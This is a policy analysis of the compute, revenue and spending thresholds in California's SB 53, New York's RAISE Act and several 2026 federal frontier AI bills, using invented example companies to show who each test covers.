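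The final September text was also broader in one respect. A laboratory with a huge model and $80 million in revenue would have had no duties under the July amendments, but now it must publish a short report with each new model, covering basics such as the release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarize their risk assessments, and regularly tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about risks from models they use internally.

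Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the earlier veto, and it took effect in January 2026. His objection about small models applies to SB 53 too, because the compute threshold is the same. But a badly chosen threshold does less harm when the law requires disclosure rather than a way to shut the model down. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require them to.

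### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with thresholds based on spending. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, or one distilled from such a model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. A company was a large developer if it had spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million on compute for all its frontier models combined.

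Any model in the first group would alone have taken its developer's total past $100 million. The $5 million figure therefore mattered only for distilled models, which both the EU's count and California's largely miss. A startup that spent $8 million distilling someone else's model would still have been exempt, because its total was far below $100 million. A large laboratory could not have avoided the law by selling only a distilled version of a model it kept private.

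Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, a common practice in New York. The amendments of March 2026 replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, so the heaviest duties will apply above 10^26 FLOPs and $500 million in revenue. Hochul presented the result as a common benchmark for the two states. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

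Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. Using the same test in each state spares companies from calculating their status several times, but it also repeats any mistake in California's test. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in carrying out its law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

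### Four companies, three tests

The companies in this table are invented. The cost of compute assumes $2 per chip-hour, as above.

| Company | Training compute and cost | Revenue last year | SB 1047 (vetoed) | New York's original test | California's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory funded by investors | 2 × 10^26, $280 million | $15 million | Covered | Covered | Lighter duties |
| Chatbot company | 3 × 10^26, $420 million | $900 million | Covered | Covered | Full duties |
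| Bank that trains its own model | 6 × 10^25, $84 million | $40 billion | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Software firm that adapts a free model | 10^24, $1.4 million | $600 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The hardest case for a revenue test is a laboratory that has $280 million for one training run but little revenue. It could easily pay someone to write a safety framework, but the law does not require it to. Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling a product. Its training compute is not public and may or may not exceed 10^26 operations.

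The lighter treatment can reasonably be defended because a company with few customers has released little to the public, so its models have had less chance to cause harm. But California's law also covers risks inside a company, such as a model escaping its developer's control, and these do not depend on sales. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of internal risks only from companies with revenue above $500 million, so it would get none from the laboratory.

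The bank can afford compliance more easily than anyone else in the table, but it has no duties because the compute test comes first and its model falls below the threshold. In Europe the same model would be at six times the threshold for systemic risk. The bank's exemption fits the purpose of the Californian law, which concerns the most advanced models and not the use of AI by rich firms.

The software firm's model might be among the most capable in the table, since it started from a free model that could have taken 4 × 10^26 FLOPs to train. It is exempt because California counts the compute that the developer itself used. The EU's one-third rule would give a similar result.

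California counts revenue from the preceding calendar year. If a developer above the compute threshold of 10^26 operations earned $30 million in 2025 and $700 million in 2026, it would have lighter duties throughout 2026 and full duties from January 1, 2027. A company growing this fast can therefore sell a very popular model for most of a year under the rules for small developers.

### Affiliates

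California adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that have the same owner. A technology group therefore cannot qualify for the lighter duties by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales. xAI, for example, bought the social network X in March 2025, so X's advertising revenue counts toward the $500 million threshold.

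The AI law's revenue rule is stronger than the one in California's privacy law, which does not add up related companies' revenues. But the AI law does not define control by a fixed percentage. An investor with a minority stake usually lacks control, so its revenue would not count, however much of the laboratory's computing it paid for.

Only the revenue test mentions affiliates. If one subsidiary trained a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOPs and a sister company refined it with another 4 × 10^25, each could argue that it had not used 10^26 FLOPs itself. A court might well treat the two as one developer, but the wording is less clear for compute than for revenue.

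### Would anyone outside notice avoidance?

The documented disputes over these thresholds have taken place in legislatures, where trade associations helped to raise the revenue threshold before it applied to anyone. Avoidance would be hard to detect once the laws were in force. California's transparency reports do not have to include training compute, and a developer that stops just short of 10^26 operations files nothing. The EU, by contrast, receives a compute estimate from each company above its threshold. Private laboratories do not have to publish their revenue, so any clustering of companies just below $500 million would also go unseen.

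A fall in a developer's training compute would not by itself show that the developer was avoiding a legal threshold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5 earlier that year. This drop came before SB 53 became law, and happened because OpenAI shifted effort from the first stage of training to later refinement.

The incentive to avoid the law is also weak for now. A developer that stays under 10^26 operations must accept a less capable model than its rivals have, just to avoid paperwork and a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Holding revenue under $500 million would cost far more than the framework does. The incentive would be stronger if developers above the thresholds had to wait for government permission to release a model, as one bill in Congress proposes.

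### Regulating companies or models

SB 53 identifies developers by their models, then uses company revenue to decide how much each developer must do. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would go further and start with the company. In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper on entity-based regulation, they proposed spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger.

They argue that much of the risk comes from what a developer does across all its models. It may store model weights carelessly or use an unreleased system for its own research, and a rule tied to one finished model is poorly suited to regulating such conduct. A threshold based on spending would also stay useful for longer as training methods change. A developer that moves computing from training to answering questions may fall below a compute threshold, but its total spending on AI would still be high. A small company could also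 experiment without calculating FLOPs.

Critics reply that money is a poor guide to danger. The training run for DeepSeek's V3 cost a reported $5.6 million, and a specialized biological model can cost less. A company-based rule would miss a small developer with one dangerous model. A trigger based on revenue alone would also cover supermarkets and banks. To exclude them, lawmakers would have to define frontier AI work, which raises again the question of which models count.

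The argument for company-based rules is strongest for duties that concern a company's conduct, such as security, whistleblower protection and oversight of internal use. It is weaker for a requirement to test or approve a model before release. A developer's low revenue is no reason to skip testing a dangerous model, although it might justify public funding for the test. Spending seems a better trigger than revenue, because a developer's spending rises before its model is finished, while its revenue usually rises afterwards.

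### Who can change the numbers

SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027, and its $100 million cost test would have risen with inflation. SB 53's July draft would similarly have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" every year. The Attorney General would have had to consider how early, simply and verifiably a company could determine whether it was a large developer, criteria similar to those in the governor's report.

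Even under that power, if the Attorney General found that developers with less revenue, or those well behind the frontier, posed a catastrophic risk, the official could only send a proposal to the legislature. The change in September extended this approach to the whole definition. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definition, but only legislators can act on the advice. Legislators can move quickly when they agree, as New York's did when they replaced the state's test within three months of the governor's signature. But each change reopens the negotiation, and companies that have gained an exemption will lobby to keep it.

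California's compute threshold has so far come to cover more models without being amended. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, up from none when Biden chose the figure. A fixed number can therefore cover more developers than intended.

### Congress turns to spending

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the first version of a federal bill as a discussion draft. It would have blocked state AI laws for three years, and it used the same $500 million revenue test for large developers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that, unlike the state laws, the draft applied even its basic "frontier developer" category only to companies with more than $50 million in revenue. The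 investor-funded laboratory in the table would therefore have had no duties under the draft.

The bill that followed in July, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), kept the 10^26 threshold for frontier models and dropped the revenue requirement for basic frontier developers. It then added two levels above them, both measured over the preceding 36 months and recalculated on the first day of each month:

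- A large frontier developer had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large frontier developer had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

Large developers would publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year. Very large ones would also undergo assessments by organizations that the Commerce Department licenses.

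The bill's revenue test of $50 million over three years is about $17 million a year, one-thirtieth of California's, so spending would usually decide which developers count as large. The chatbot company would qualify if it had spent $1 billion but not if it had spent $700 million, although California would impose full duties in both cases. The investor-funded laboratory would still escape the "large" category if it had spent $2 billion over the three years and earned $25 million, because the bill requires developers to meet both tests. The EU's Digital Markets Act avoids this problem by accepting either turnover or market value.

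The bill's definition of affiliates refers to companies that control one another "through an intermediary". Read literally, it might leave out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, which is the simplest corporate structure. The sponsors presumably did not intend this, but the wording needs fixing because the rule exists to stop groups from dividing their revenue.

The bill would let a new Commerce Department official raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years, taking into account inflation, training costs and advances in algorithms. Inflation is a reason to raise the thresholds, but better algorithms can be a reason to lower them, and in that case the official could only leave them unchanged.

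### The dispute over 10^25

In October 2026, a different draft, reportedly written by Anthropic, circulated in Washington with a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked it in an October 17 post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to Kyrylenko's *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (2026), the draft defines a catastrophe much as California does, as more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

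Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation. Sacks argued that the leading models now use around 10^27 FLOPs, about 100 times the proposed threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that the cost would fall on smaller developers and could give better-funded laboratories an advantage.

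The cost of training supports Sacks's claim about who could be covered. Training with 10^25 FLOPs costs about $14 million, which a startup can spend after one good funding round. "Most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration for now, because most software companies adapt other people's models rather than train one of this size. Anthropic exceeds the threshold many times over, so it costs the company nothing extra, and rivals have reason to examine its motives. Sacks also has an interest, as an investor in startups.

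The objection applies mainly to a compute threshold used alone. If the draft limited its heavier duties to companies above a revenue or spending threshold, as California does, the startup would have only the basic duties. A lower compute threshold combined with such a test can burden small companies about as much as a higher one without it, but the lower threshold also gives the government information about models behind the frontier.

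### Three bills in December 2026

By early December, Congress had three main proposals, none of them law. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had published an outline and then a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. On December 3, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which targets the "most advanced" AI development, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.

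Public debate about these bills has focused on the government's powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares who would test models and who could block them, but not how large a developer would have to be to be covered. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) announced the SAFE AI outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, which refers to "frontier models" without giving a numerical threshold.

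A threshold matters more when the law gives the government stronger powers. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so two developers with nearly identical models could face very different delays if only one were above the threshold. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities, or the inputs to developing models, may grow. Officials could then use compute to limit a developer as well as to decide whether the law applies.

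Unlike the June draft, none of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so California's and New York's thresholds would still apply to companies that a federal law exempted. The bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027, though their sponsors can reintroduce them. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on California's definitions are due on January 1, 2027.
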